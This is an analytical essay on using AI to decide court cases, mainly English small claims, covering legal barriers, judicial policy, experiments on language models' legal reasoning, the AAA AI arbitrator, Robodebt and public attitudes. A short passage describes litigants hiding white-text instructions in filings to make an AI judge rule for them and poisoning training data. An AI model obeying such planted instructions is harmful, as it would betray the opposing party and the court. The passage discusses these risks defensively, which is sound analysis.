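An AI judge in the county court would almost certainly require an Act of Parliament. Vos said so in June, arguing that the right to a human judge is deeply entrenched in the constitution. The legislation governing the county court also lists the kinds of judge who can sit there, all of them human. A 2018 Act already lets court staff who aren't judges carry out some judicial functions. It authorises only human staff, but Parliament could take a similar approach to AI.

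The courts can try out new procedures more quickly by issuing a pilot practice direction, which can override the ordinary procedural rules without going before Parliament. It can't override an Act, so it could not make software a judge. Briggs also gives a reason to be wary of pilots. One such direction, for an electronic filing system, was drafted in a hurry and stayed in force for almost ten years.

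Legislation could meet the requirement that a tribunal be "established by law" and put judges in control of the system, but the Strasbourg court might still not regard the AI as independent and impartial. If Parliament clearly required AI adjudication, British courts would have to apply the Act, although the higher courts could declare it incompatible with the Convention. A losing party could then bring a case against the UK in the Strasbourg court.

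### The judges' October 2026 policy

The judges' own policy is a separate obstacle, because it says AI may support judicial decisions but not replace them. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary published the policy statement on 9 October 2026 to guide senior judges as they work with the courts service and the Ministry of Justice on training, pilots and new tools. Scottish Legal News reported that a steering group under the lead judge for AI must assess the legal and ethical issues before any new use goes ahead.

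Lord Sales's suggestion for low-value civil disputes clearly conflicts with this policy if the AI would decide cases in the county court. The parties' consent would not remove the conflict, because the ban on using AI to determine outcomes has no reported exception for it. His other suggestions conflict less with the policy, which applies to judges but not to private arbitrators, and probably not to public officials.

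Lord Sales was proposing experiments, so the conflict may be about timing. The judges will keep their policy under review as the technology develops and they learn from pilots, and they could relax it without asking Parliament. But even if they dropped the ban, a county court would have no legal power to let an AI decide a claim.

The table sets out the legal position for each kind of case. It divides low-value civil disputes in two because that position depends heavily on whether someone's honesty is in question.

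| Class of case | Waiver | Review by a human court | Remaining obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business disputes under an agreed clause | Strong, if both sides could have refused | Limited challenge, as in arbitration | Independence of the AI's supplier; data rules where individuals are involved |
| Planning | Weak, because neighbours are affected too | Good fit with *Bryan* | No clear legal power; use of discretion; unclear reasons |
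| Regulatory | Weak, if refusing could cost a trader her licence | Good for technical judgments, weaker for misconduct | No clear legal power; a judge must be able to reconsider penalties |
| Welfare | Weak, if the claimant urgently needs the money | Good for broad judgments, doubtful where honesty is the issue | No clear legal power; stricter data rules for health |
| Low-value civil disputes with agreed facts | Possible, if both sides understand and can refuse without penalty | Probably needs a full appeal on fact and law | Act of Parliament; October 2026 policy |
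| Low-value civil disputes about honesty | Possible on the same conditions, but riskier | Needs a fresh hearing before a judge | Act of Parliament; October 2026 policy; judges may have to hear many cases again |

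## How well AI decides cases in experiments and in use

Before deferring to an AI's decision about a loft room or a benefit payment, a reviewing court would want to know how often the AI gets such cases right. Researchers have begun to measure this by giving language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, cases that human judges have decided. In the best-known experiments, the models followed the law more closely than the judges did, but the researchers doubt that this makes the models better judges.

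### Federal judges against GPT-4o and GPT-5

In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran tested GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, with an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. Participants decided a simulated appeal in a war crimes case, which came in four versions. The case materials portrayed the defendant either sympathetically or unsympathetically, and the lower court's decision either followed precedent or departed from it. Sympathy for the defendant swayed the judges, but GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, much as law students had done in the experiment.

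In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, Posner and Saran (2025) describe trying to make the model behave more like a judge. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and explicitly told it to consider sympathy. Its answers mentioned the sympathetic facts but treated them as legally irrelevant. This account comes from a summary in the paper that a chatbot drafted and they edited.

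Their follow-up paper, *Silicon Formalism*, tested newer models on a more ordinary dispute, about which state's law should govern a lawsuit over a car accident. An earlier team had put the same question to 61 federal judges, asking some to apply a fixed rule and others a looser standard. The judges reached inconsistent results and occasionally got the facts or the law wrong, while the AI models made no mistakes, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro followed the law every time under both the rule and the standard.

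A "mistake" here means a departure from the law as the researchers read it. A judge may depart from the obvious answer because a loose standard gives her some discretion. Federal judges also have clerks to prepare technical questions like this one, so the experiment may understate how accurate their courts are. Even so, the result makes outdated the objection that language models can't reliably apply a legal rule to agreed facts. A model that can do this could probably apply a 24-hour notice clause to six cancelled piano lessons.

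Ignoring sympathy would often be an advantage in judging a small claim. If a customer sues over a broken washing machine, the same evidence should lead to the same result whether she is a charming pensioner or a rude landlord.

### Agreement, correctness and consistency

The quality of an AI's decisions can be measured by agreement (how often it reaches the same result as a human judge), legal correctness (whether the law and the evidence support the result) and consistency (whether the same case gets the same result every time). GPT-4o disagreed with the judges but kept to precedent, so it did badly on agreement and well on legal correctness.

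A high rate of agreement can be easy to achieve. People win 60% of the benefit appeals that reach a hearing, so a program that allowed every appeal without reading it would agree with the tribunal 60% of the time. In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) had four models forecast the decision in every case argued before the US Supreme Court in the term that began in October 2025. The models predicted some aspects of the decisions surprisingly well, but the usual measures of accuracy overstated how well they did.

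Judges also disagree with one another, so an AI's rate of agreement with a judge is hard to interpret without knowing how often judges agree. Suppose two county court judges separately decided the same 100 small claims and reached the same result in 85. An AI that matched one of the judges in 85 cases would agree with her as often as her colleague did, and it would be unfair to expect it to match her in all 100.

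Correctness is harder to measure because somebody has to know the right answer, and a convincing judgment can be wrong. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), models took the qualifying exam for the Polish board that hears appeals about public contracts. Their answers averaged 72% for factual correctness but less than 40% for legal reasoning. Yet judgments drafted by the most advanced models, notably GPT-4.1, looked real at first glance. GPT-4.1 is now well out of date, so the scores are a poor guide to current models, but newer models presumably write at least as convincingly.

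*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, a small 2026 study of European Court of Human Rights cases, gives a more recent reason for caution. Human assessors scored the models' reasoning, and its thoroughness had almost no correlation with whether the model had predicted the outcome correctly (0.08 across 60 answers). If the same is true of small claims, a judge who checks an AI's decision mainly by reading its reasons may approve wrong decisions about as readily as right ones. AI models tested as assessors agreed with one another but not reliably with the humans, so a court couldn't safely leave the checking to a second AI.

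Models may also know some legal systems better than others. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested several models, including GPT-5.4, and found that 53.2% of their answers were correct overall. They would probably do better on English law, because they have much more English legal writing to learn from. But they might mix in American rules, or apply English procedure to a Scottish claim.

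Current models are fairly consistent. In *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026), six models each judged the same customer-support conversations three times. Five of the six scored at least 0.85 on a scale where 1 means that repeated verdicts always match and 0 means that they match no more often than they would by chance.

*Generative Gap Filling* (2026) found far more disagreement among people than among models. It also cites research on juvenile courts in Louisiana, where judges imposed longer sentences in the week after the state university's football team unexpectedly lost. A football result would presumably not affect an AI judge's decisions, but if the AI counted 24 hours' notice from the end of a piano lesson instead of the start, it would consistently give families the wrong answer.

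### Fairness and what is reasonable

Suppose the piano teacher's pupil breaks her arm 23 hours before a lesson. Her family has missed the 24-hour cancellation deadline by an hour, but many people would hesitate to make them pay. In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) studied such conflicts between a rule and a fair result. They compared three models with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments that produced about 50,000 decisions.

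The people weighed the rule against fairness. The models largely ignored fairness when told to follow the law, and ignored the legal rules when told to decide according to justice. Asking for reasons or supplying precedents made little difference. Asking the models to consider sympathy for a litigant, or to predict what a judge would do, made them somewhat less rigid, though still much more rigid than the people. Posner and Saran had not managed to make GPT-4o less rigid.

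Katz and Zamir used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, none of which is current. However, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were just as strict in the car accident experiment, so this strictness may persist in better models.

This strictness may be acceptable when a contract is clear, since a human judge would also have to apply the 24-hour clause and might have little room to help the family. It is more of a problem when the law requires a judgment about what is reasonable. A builder must use reasonable care and skill, and a shop must repair a faulty washing machine within a reasonable time. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) points out that it would be impressive for a model to match people's judgments of what is reasonable, because it would be applying a standard rather than a rule. Katz and Zamir also found that models vary much less than people do, so an AI judge might apply the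 same idea of a reasonable delay to every customer, whether or not most people shared it.

### When the wording or the model changes

The family might only hint at cancelling, by texting the piano teacher that their daughter has a temperature and tomorrow "isn't looking good". Most parents would think this cancelled the lesson, although the message doesn't literally say so. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* includes 36 cases in which a customer only indirectly mentions something that would make an exception relevant. Depending on the model, 43% to 92% of the verdicts followed the literal reading.

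The language of the rule also affected the verdicts. Claude Sonnet 5.5, the most consistent of the six models when given the same request repeatedly, read the messages literally in 78% of its verdicts when the rule was in Korean and in 65% when it was in English. The rules were customer-service rules rather than laws, but small claims often require the same comparison between a vague message and a written term.

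Models can also disagree about what a law means. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) describes how eight leading models interpreted a European ban on some uses of biometric data, such as images of people's faces. Four concluded that the ban covered a system sold to police forces, and four concluded that it did not. They differed over one clause, which the European Commission and civil-society groups also interpret differently. So neither answer is necessarily a mistake, but a court that adopted one of these models would settle the question when it chose which model to use.

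The differences can be much larger. In *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, Rizner and Krzus (2025) asked models whether someone should break a contract when a better offer comes along and the other side can be fully compensated. In the main test, according to Vanderbilt Law School's summary, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time and Claude Opus 4.1 in 3.9% of cases. Telling the models to act as an attorney made some more likely to recommend this and others less likely. The models were advising one party, and a judge doesn't have to decide whether breaking a contract was wise. But the results show that capable models can differ widely in how much weight they give a promise, and an update could change that weight without any change in the law.

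### Disputed, forged and hostile evidence

Most of these experiments gave the model a settled account of the facts, which many small claims lack. None tested whether an AI could question the two friends who disagree about the £900 and work out which one was lying, so the excellent results on the car accident are weak evidence that an AI could decide their case.

An AI might also favour one party because of who they are or how they write. Researchers usually test for this by changing only one detail of a case. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) did this with the prestige of a person's occupation, employer and qualifications. Writing style may matter more in the small claims process, where many people have no lawyer. In a 2024 article in *Nature*, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues reported that language models were more likely to recommend convicting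 a speaker of African American English than a speaker of standard American English, even though the models had no other information about either speaker. Those models are old, and current ones may or may not have the same bias.

A party who argues better may also have an advantage before an AI judge, as she does before a human one. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out a way to measure this. One model writes arguments for each side, and another decides how an American, English or Irish court should rule. A court could use the same method to find out how much a clumsy statement harms a litigant's case when the other side files a polished one.

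In 2025 a Californian judge, Victoria Kolakowski, threw out a housing case, *Mendones v Cushman & Wakefield*, after concluding that a video of a supposed witness was a deepfake. She had noticed that the person's face and voice seemed wrong. An AI might detect some forgeries better than she could, for example by examining the data stored with a file, but it could not do so if it received only a typed summary of the video.

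Hidden instructions are a danger specific to AI judges. A litigant could add white text to a white page telling the system to find in her favour. A human reader would not see it, but software that extracts all the text from the document might treat it as a command. In July 2025 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei found such instructions in 17 academic papers, apparently meant to obtain good reviews from AI. Courts could guard against this by giving the system only what is visible on the page, but a litigant could still include a visible instruction somewhere in hundreds of pages of exhibits.

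Someone could also tamper with the material a model learns from. Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT Replace Judges?* reports a speaker's account of research by Google computer scientists, who found that planting a false fact in this way could cost as little as $60. A company with thousands of similar claims might have a reason to do this, though nobody would for a single dispute over a washing machine.

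### The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that runs private arbitrations, offers the closest working example of Lord Sales's idea of consent. In November 2025 it opened an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes that can be decided from documents alone. Both sides must choose to use it, according to the association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025).

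In the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator system, the parties submit their arguments and evidence, and the AI summarises them. After the parties check the summaries, the AI analyses the dispute and drafts an award. A human arbitrator then reviews the draft, changes it if necessary and issues the final award. The association's *AI Arbitrator* (2025) states that the decision remains the human's, so the system isn't AI adjudication despite its name.

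The parties never see the AI's draft, so they can't tell how much of it the arbitrator changed. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* discusses a Canadian decision that set aside an award because the arbitrator had relied too heavily on AI. It raises the question of how anyone could detect such reliance in an award without obvious errors such as invented cases. Published figures on the share of drafts that arbitrators changed, and on how often the changes altered the winner or the sum awarded, would help to answer this, but none could be found.

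The association advertises decisions 20% to 25% faster and costs at least 35% lower than in ordinary documents-only cases. It was already giving these figures in October 2025, before the service opened, and attributed them to early testing. The savings may turn out to be real, but the figures didn't come from completed cases. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) found that the service had issued no awards by March 2026, partly because both parties have to agree to use it. Any British scheme that depends on both sides' consent could start just as slowly.

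The narrow scope removes many of the hardest problems. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) notes that the service covers only construction cases decided on documents alone, which excludes disputes that depend on whether a witness is telling the truth. The association trained the system on its own past awards, about 1,400 of them according to Law360's *The AI Arbitrator* (2025), and had experts label examples to refine it. Few other kinds of dispute have a comparable collection of cases that arbitrators decided without witnesses. The county court would struggle to assemble one because its judges rarely publish their small claims decisions.

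The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page describes a companion tool that lets one party submit its side of a case and see how an arbitrator might decide it. The tool could encourage people to settle or drop weak claims. But if parties could preview an AI judge's decisions in the same way, a parking company could test fifty versions of its standard claim and file the one that won most often, while the driver would probably write only one defence. Human judges are harder to test claims on, because nobody can ask them to decide the same case fifty times.

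In *We Built Judge.ai. And You Should Buy It*, Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025) say that Arbitrus, their private arbitration system, automates the whole process and performs as well as human arbitrators. They are selling it, so the claim needs an independent test. They also say that it cuts the cost of a dispute from $100,000 to a flat $10,000. That price may appeal to a large company, but in a dispute over a washing machine it would be many times what the machine is worth.

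### British Columbia, Brazil, China and Estonia

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal does work much closer to the county court's. It handles about 8,800 disputes a year, including small claims under 5,000 Canadian dollars and disputes about flats and motor accidents, according to its *2024/2025 Annual Report*. People answer questions about their problem in an online guide called the Solution Explorer, which directs them to information and the right form. If the parties can't agree, they usually send in written evidence and a human member of the tribunal decides. Colleagues review the decision before it becomes final, and a party can then ask the province's Supreme Court to review it, according to the encyclopedia article *Civil Resolution Tribunal*.

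The Civil Resolution Tribunal is good evidence that people can pursue small disputes online and in writing, but software doesn't decide its cases, so it isn't evidence about AI adjudication. Going online hasn't ended delays. In the tribunal's *Participant Survey* (2026) for June, most of the 41 respondents were satisfied in most respects, but the tribunal said it was still trying to cope with a high volume of claims and to work faster.

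Brazil's courts use AI on a larger scale, under a national resolution of March 2025. Briggs explains that the resolution strongly favours tools supplied by the courts over commercial chatbots, and requires training for judges who use either. Judges may choose whether to mention AI in a written decision, but the court's internal system must record that they used it. The resolution doesn't allow a chatbot to decide a case by itself, so Brazil's experience is with AI that assists judges. Researchers could use the internal records to compare how often higher courts overturn decisions made with and without AI.

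American judges also use AI to help them. In a survey cited in *From Process to Evidence* (2026), more than 60% of 112 federal judges had used at least one AI tool in their work, and 30% had used one for legal research.

Chesterman (2022) describes an avatar of a young-looking female judge, designed by computer scientists, that guided people through the procedures of Beijing's internet court. In December 2022 China's Supreme People's Court said that AI must not make decisions in place of a judge, however advanced it becomes. Chinese courts have since introduced tools that draft judgments, and we can't tell from the rule how carefully busy judges read the drafts.

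Estonia's "robot judge" seems never to have existed. In March 2019 the American magazine Wired reported that the country's justice ministry wanted an AI to decide claims of less than €7,000. Lawyers and academics repeated the story for years. In February 2022 the ministry published a denial, saying that Estonia had no such project and no ambition to replace human judges with AI. It was looking at automating procedural steps, including parts of the process for undisputed debts, which is more like a British default judgment.

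None of these public systems lets an AI make the final ruling on a disputed claim, so their results can't be used to calculate an error rate or an appeal rate for AI adjudication.

### Robodebt

The largest relevant failure was Robodebt, an automated system with no language model. The Australian government used it between 2015 and 2019 to look for people it had overpaid in benefits. The system compared the income people had reported to the benefits agency with their tax records. The agency paid benefits according to a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax records often showed only their total earnings over a much longer period, such as a year.

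The system dealt with this by averaging. Suppose a woman earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. The system divided her annual income of A$13,000 by 26 and counted A$500 as earned in every fortnight, including those when she had no work. It then treated her as having hidden earnings while on benefits and owing money back. The average was right only for people whose pay was steady all year, and many people on benefits had irregular work.

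A letter told people to explain the difference. If they didn't reply, or couldn't find payslips from several years earlier, the agency could charge them a debt based on the average. In effect, the agency left people to disprove debts without first proving that they owed them.

In 2021 Justice Bernard Murphy, the Federal Court judge who approved a settlement of the victims' lawsuit, put the unlawful debts at at least A$1.76 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of that total. The debts averaged roughly A$4,000 per person, which many courts would treat as a small claim.

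People had a right to human review, and a royal commission that reported in July 2023 investigated why that hadn't stopped the scheme. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging did not fit the legislation, but officials went ahead. Many people paid because they assumed the government's figures were right or found it too hard to argue. Some of those who went to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal won, and from 2017 one of its members, Terry Carney, ruled that an average alone could not prove a debt.

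Those rulings came from the tribunal's first level, which does not publish its decisions on benefits. The government did not appeal to the next level, where a ruling would have been public, and it kept using averaging on everyone else. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the government withdrew the debt before the court could rule on it. That November, it conceded a second case, brought by Deanna Amato.

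Robodebt's software did what officials had designed it to do, so the scheme isn't evidence that modern AI makes arithmetical mistakes. A more intelligent program with the same instructions might have defended the debts more persuasively. The scheme is, however, strong evidence against relying on individual appeals to catch a repeated error. To avoid the same failure under Lord Sales's model for welfare decisions, somebody would have to publish each ruling against the system, correct the system and search for other people the error had affected, whether or not they had appealed.

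### The test that nobody has run on English small claims

The closest British research, *The CLC-UKET Dataset* (2024), draws on 52,339 employment tribunal decisions, about 63% of them only a page long. Many of these short decisions record that someone withdrew a claim or that an employer failed to respond, so the researchers left most of them out. They used GPT-4 to extract the facts from the remaining judgments and asked models to predict who had won.

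A judge writes down the facts after hearing the evidence and deciding whom to believe, so predicting the outcome from those facts is much easier than deciding the case from what the parties filed. If the judgment says that a manager's account was inconsistent with his emails, for example, the model doesn't have to detect the inconsistency. Software can also learn patterns that correlate with winning but have nothing to do with the strength of the claim. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) examines this problem in the same tribunals. Its guide for labelling cases counts a claimant as winning even if the employer simply failed to respond in time.

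The county court lacks even this kind of research, and no experiment on its small claims can be found. It is also unclear how often human judges get small claims wrong. Few losers have enough money at stake to justify paying for an appeal, so a low number of appeals would not prove that the decisions were good.

The courts could learn a lot about how well an AI decides cases without letting it decide any. With the parties' permission, they could give an AI the original papers in several hundred disputed claims and record its decisions before the judge ruled. A second judge could independently decide a sample of the same claims, to show how often judges agree. Where the results differed, experienced judges could review the evidence without knowing which decision was the AI's. The courts would need to report results for claims that depend on a witness's honesty separately from those for claims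 on agreed facts, because a good average could hide many mistakes about honesty. *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Martin, 2026) argues for a secure testing environment under judges' control. It concerns American courts, but this sort of trial would be a good use for such an environment in England.

Such a trial would not show how people behave once an AI's decisions count. Parking companies might learn which phrases help them win, some litigants might hide instructions to the AI in their submissions, and a customer who lost might accept a wrong decision because it looked authoritative. The courts could invite people to attack the system with invented claims before using it on real ones. To find out whether losing parties would recognise a bad decision and ask for human review, the courts would probably have to let an AI decide some real disputes and check a random sample of its decisions,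 including those nobody had challenged.

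## What judges, lawyers and the public think of AI decisions

Testing AI on real disputes would require litigants who were willing to let it decide their cases. Senior judges disagree about how willing people will be, and about whether their willingness would be enough to justify using AI this way.

### Judges who expect AI to decide some cases

Sir Geoffrey Vos set out the case for AI decisions in a series of lectures before he retired as Master of the Rolls in the autumn of 2026. His main reason is cost. In April, Vos said that "basic economics" would bring machines into routine judicial decisions. In August, he predicted that litigants might choose a ruling in minutes, at little or no charge, over a wait of months or years for a judge. He thinks machine rulings may start with calculations, such as compensation for an injury or the value of a minority shareholder's stake in a company. He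 also thinks the low price will probably lead people to accept machine rulings on small disputes.

He points out that people already accept some machine decisions. eBay decides 60 million disputes a year within 24 hours, reportedly 90% of them without human involvement. This is good evidence that people will use a fast automated process when little is at stake. But eBay can see the payment and often the parcel's tracking record. A buyer who dislikes eBay's decision can also usually still sue the seller, whereas a court's ruling on the washing machine would be much harder to escape.

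According to Canadian Lawyer's *Artificial intelligence could become the preferred judge of minor disputes*, Sir Geoffrey wants the profession to prepare for AI that decides civil and criminal cases at least as reliably as people do. Even then, he would keep human judges, because he thinks humans should make the final decision on appeal about a person's basic rights and should adapt legal principles as society changes. He also thinks people need other people to help them understand and accept a ruling. For example, a tenant may need weeks to come to terms with a machine's decision, made in seconds, that she must leave her home.

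He is therefore confident in his forecast but strictly insists on fully informed consent, and he wants lawyers to set limits before AI is adopted by default because of the savings. His position supports Lord Sales's suggestion that parties might agree to an AI decision. It also leaves some room for AI in welfare cases, because he accepts that the government may use AI to work out someone's pension, provided that person can challenge the result before a human judge.

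Mrs Justice Joanna Smith's suggestion about traffic and parking disputes, which Janes reported, is narrower. Many of these cases depend on a time, a ticket and the wording of a sign. But a driver might say a branch hid the sign, and somebody would then have to decide whether to believe him.

### Lord Briggs's "democratic question"

In his May speech, Lord Briggs said that whether AI replaces judges is a "democratic question", not one for judges to decide, because it depends on what the public wants and will pay for. If machines could decide cases faster, more cheaply and almost as well, taxpayers would have to say how much they would spend to keep human judges.

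He expects people's willingness to let AI decide a case to depend on what they could lose. He thinks people who would let a robot decide a dispute about a second-hand kettle would still want a human if they could lose their liberty, their home or access to their children, or if they faced financial ruin. He bases this guess on discussions during his review of the civil courts ten years ago, long before anyone had used ChatGPT, and he expects people's views on which cases need a human to change.

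A limit based on the size of the claim would match Lord Briggs's distinction only roughly. A self-employed decorator who loses a £6,000 claim might have to sell his van and stop working, while a supermarket could lose ten times as much with little effect on its business. To follow the distinction, a court would have to ask how losing would affect each party, which is harder to put on a form than a sum of money.

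The two judges also differ about whose agreement matters. If Parliament sent every small claim to an AI because most voters wanted lower taxes, it would have answered Lord Briggs's question, but a customer who objected would have no choice in her own case. Sir Geoffrey would want her consent as well as a change in the law. Requiring her consent would protect her better, but it would probably also keep the number of AI decisions low.

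Sarah Sackman, the courts minister, has said that AI could "technically" decide cases, but that the question was whether it should and "what we might lose" if it did. The Law Society Gazette's *British minister wants debate on AI judgments* reports her remarks.

Lord Briggs wants judges to speak up while the public makes up its mind about AI in the courts. He believes human judges are mainly irreplaceable, and he wants them to work out which of their qualities a machine lacks and persuade people to pay for those qualities. He also asks for complete openness about how far AI already helps or replaces judges. Without it, voters might think they were choosing whether to let AI into the courts when it was already writing first drafts of judgments.

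### Judges and lawyers who are more cautious

Lord Reed's main concern is public trust. In February he warned students that AI without proper checks "could destroy trust" in the courts, Botsford reported. He mentioned a dispute over a child and the Supreme Court's 87-page decision on the meaning of the word "woman", which he said required judgment and had no mathematical solution. Neither is a simple case like a dispute over a kettle, and he had earlier left open which cases AI could decide.

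Lord Sumption, a retired Supreme Court justice, accepts that AI can help judges work through huge quantities of documents, but he told Daily Telegraph readers in June that judging is "an inherently human business". Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges* reports his argument that judges need to empathise with people and their failings, and that their impressions and moral responses matter as well as their logic. He also thinks people will be less willing to accept losing a case if the decision seems to come from a machine.

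Empathy can improve a decision or distort it. When a child breaks her arm 23 hours before a piano lesson, a judge who understands what happened that morning may find a fair reading of the contract that a stricter reader would miss. But in the experiment that Posner and Saran repeated with GPT-4o, sympathy swayed the federal judges in a case where the law gave it no role. Lord Sumption's argument is therefore strongest where a judge must decide what is reasonable or what is best for a child, and weaker where the decision only requires reading a clause and comparing two dates.

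The Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, has expressed "reservations" about AI in the courts, but these concern tools that help people, not AI judges. Its vice president, Brett Dixon, said in February that court interpreting needs a human who can catch cultural nuances, because a mistranslation could cause a miscarriage of justice. He also said AI was no "silver bullet" and no substitute for more staff and better buildings, AJ Bell's *UK Justice Secretary David Lammy to push for more use of AI* reported. A search found no public response from the Law Society to Lord Sales's suggestion.

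### How fair people find AI judges

Lord Sumption's prediction about how people react to machines is partly testable. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments in which 7,651 participants in total judged the fairness of decisions about criminal sentences, bail and arbitration. Some participants learned that a human had made the decision, some that an algorithm had, and some that a human had made it after seeing an algorithm's recommendation. People thought the algorithm was less fair than the human, but this difference disappeared when a human made the final decision.

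The difference disappeared even when the human had reviewed the recommendation only briefly. *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, a notice from the Dutch law journal NJB about a seminar on the research, says the researchers compared a brief review with a thorough one. Chen and colleagues call the resulting danger "human-washing", meaning that a court could make a bad automated process look fair by adding a judge who barely looks at it.

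Sir Geoffrey thinks that if a judge receives 1,000 machine recommendations, pressure of time and money will inevitably lead her to approve them. The public might then be content with a safeguard that no longer worked, so a court could not use high public satisfaction as evidence that its judges were catching mistakes.

A smaller experiment, *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (2026), had similar results. Its 264 participants assessed the fairness of a legal decision after being told that a human, an AI, or both had made it. They gave AI judges significantly lower marks for procedure and treatment of people. They rated decisions by a human and an AI together about as highly as those by a human alone.

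These experiments don't quite test Lord Sales's suggestion. In their mixed procedures a human takes part in every decision, but under his model the AI would decide and a judge would look at the case only if somebody asked. People may find his model less reassuring, especially if asking means filling in another form and paying an appeal fee. No experiment comparing the two arrangements could be found, though one would be easy to run.

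An earlier American study, *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022), tested two other ways to make an AI judge seem fairer, holding a hearing and giving an understandable decision. Its cases included a consumer arbitration, which is closer to a small claim than sentencing or bail. Participants again preferred human judges, but they thought an AI judge was fairer if it held a hearing or gave a decision they could follow. An AI that did these things could seem as fair as a human judge who did not.

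Courts in England would find it hard to use this result, because a customer with a small claim can already have a hearing before a human judge. To make up the difference, an AI would have to offer her more, such as fuller reasons or a chance to reply immediately to the shop's latest point.

In the 2022 study, people's preference for human judges seemed to depend more on their beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness than on whether they thought the judge understood the person or let her speak. The researchers describe this part of the analysis as exploratory. If the finding is right, published error rates might change people's minds about AI judges, and Lord Sumption's point about empathy may matter less to the public than to him.

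### Not everyone prefers human judges

Distrust of AI judges varies between groups. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a 2024 American study by Kim and Peng that found a general dislike of AI judges but more approval among racial and ethnic minorities. In the 2026 experiments, the gap between human and algorithm was smaller among Black participants than among White ones, according to NJB. Adding a human to the process removed the gap completely for White and conservative participants but only partly for Black liberals. This may be because people who expect human judges to be biased are less reassured when one is involved.

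The Harris Poll's *Americans' Verdict* also found support for AI judges. Nearly half of Americans said they would prefer an AI judge to a human one if they were in court, and more than four in ten thought an AI would be more likely to give a fair sentence. Eight in ten said the courts are biased and provide unequal justice. These results don't necessarily contradict the experiments, since more than half did not say they would prefer an AI. Asking people to choose between the two also encourages them to think about what is wrong with existing judges, which someone reading about a single decision may not do. The poll came with a press release and asked Americans about their own courts, so it is weak evidence of how people in the UK would feel about an AI deciding an £800 claim.

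There is little British evidence. In *Artificial intelligence & justice*, a review for the Nuffield Foundation, Sargeant (2026) counted 45 AI tools in use or development in the justice system, but found no British study of how such a tool had affected a person whose case it helped to decide. She also reports that even limited help from AI in a tribunal may make the process seem less fair and less dignified to the public. This conflicts with the experiments in which giving a human the final say removed the problem, so British litigants may not react as those participants did.

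The most detailed recent British research concerns AI that gives legal help. Keating and Gosling (2026) surveyed 1,000 people in England and Wales for the Legal Services Board, which oversees the regulators of lawyers, and held longer discussions with another 100. Their study, *AI in Legal Services*, found that people welcomed cheaper help but wanted a minimum standard of accuracy, some human oversight, and compensation for harm. They also did not want AI to take any important step without their informed consent, and were deeply uncomfortable with tools that acted on their own, even when the result was good for them. This counts against Sir Geoffrey's expectation that reliable machines will win people's confidence, though a litigant who had asked for an AI decision might feel differently from someone whose software had acted without permission.

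Sir Geoffrey also says that younger people are less hostile to machine decisions. Keating and Gosling did find that younger people, people from ethnic minorities and those who already used AI were more optimistic about AI legal services. But the groups differed mainly in how strongly they held their opinions, and all wanted safety, accountability and control.

In an Opinium survey of more than 2,000 British adults for the innovation charity Nesta, 40% trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly, while 41% thought AI was dangerous and should not be used there at all. Horton (2025), in *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns*, notes that the questions covered areas such as health, transport and social care. People who distrust AI in a hospital may well distrust it in a court, but the survey doesn't show whether they would make an exception for simple cases such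 as parking tickets.

*Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) asked about using AI for legal mediation, a milder step than an AI judge. On a scale from 1 to 5, people gave an average of 3.28 to the statement that the benefits of this use outweigh the risks, and 2.92 across three statements that AI recommendations are trustworthy, generally fair and generally unbiased. Both averages are close to the midpoint, so on balance people were neither enthusiastic nor strongly opposed.

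### Whether a long wait changes people's minds

None of these surveys and experiments is reported to have included a choice between an AI decision now and a judge's decision much later. Sir Geoffrey's forecast depends on that choice, so it could be right even if most people still think human judges are fairer. The customer may believe that a judge would give her a better hearing and still accept the AI's ruling, because she needs a washing machine this month and the small claims trial is 41 weeks away.

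A useful survey would describe her case and offer both options, with the cost and error rate of each. Researchers could vary the wait between groups, from four weeks to a year, and tell half of each group that the loser could have a fresh hearing before a judge. The answers would show how much delay people would accept to have a human decide, and how far a right to human review changed their choice. The researchers should also ask people in the shop's position, since a defendant who expects to lose may be happy to wait.

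### Objections that surveys can't settle

Some objections to AI decisions would remain even if every survey showed public approval, because people could be wrong about what is fair or could accept something bad for lack of an alternative.

One view is that a court owes people a human hearing. Chen and colleagues trace this idea to two legal philosophers. Lon Fuller thought that judging differs from other ways of settling things in that the person affected can present evidence and reasoned arguments. For Jeremy Waldron, a hearing treats people with respect because it assumes they have their own view of how the law applies to them. On these accounts, an official who reaches the right answer without listening to the person still wrongs them.

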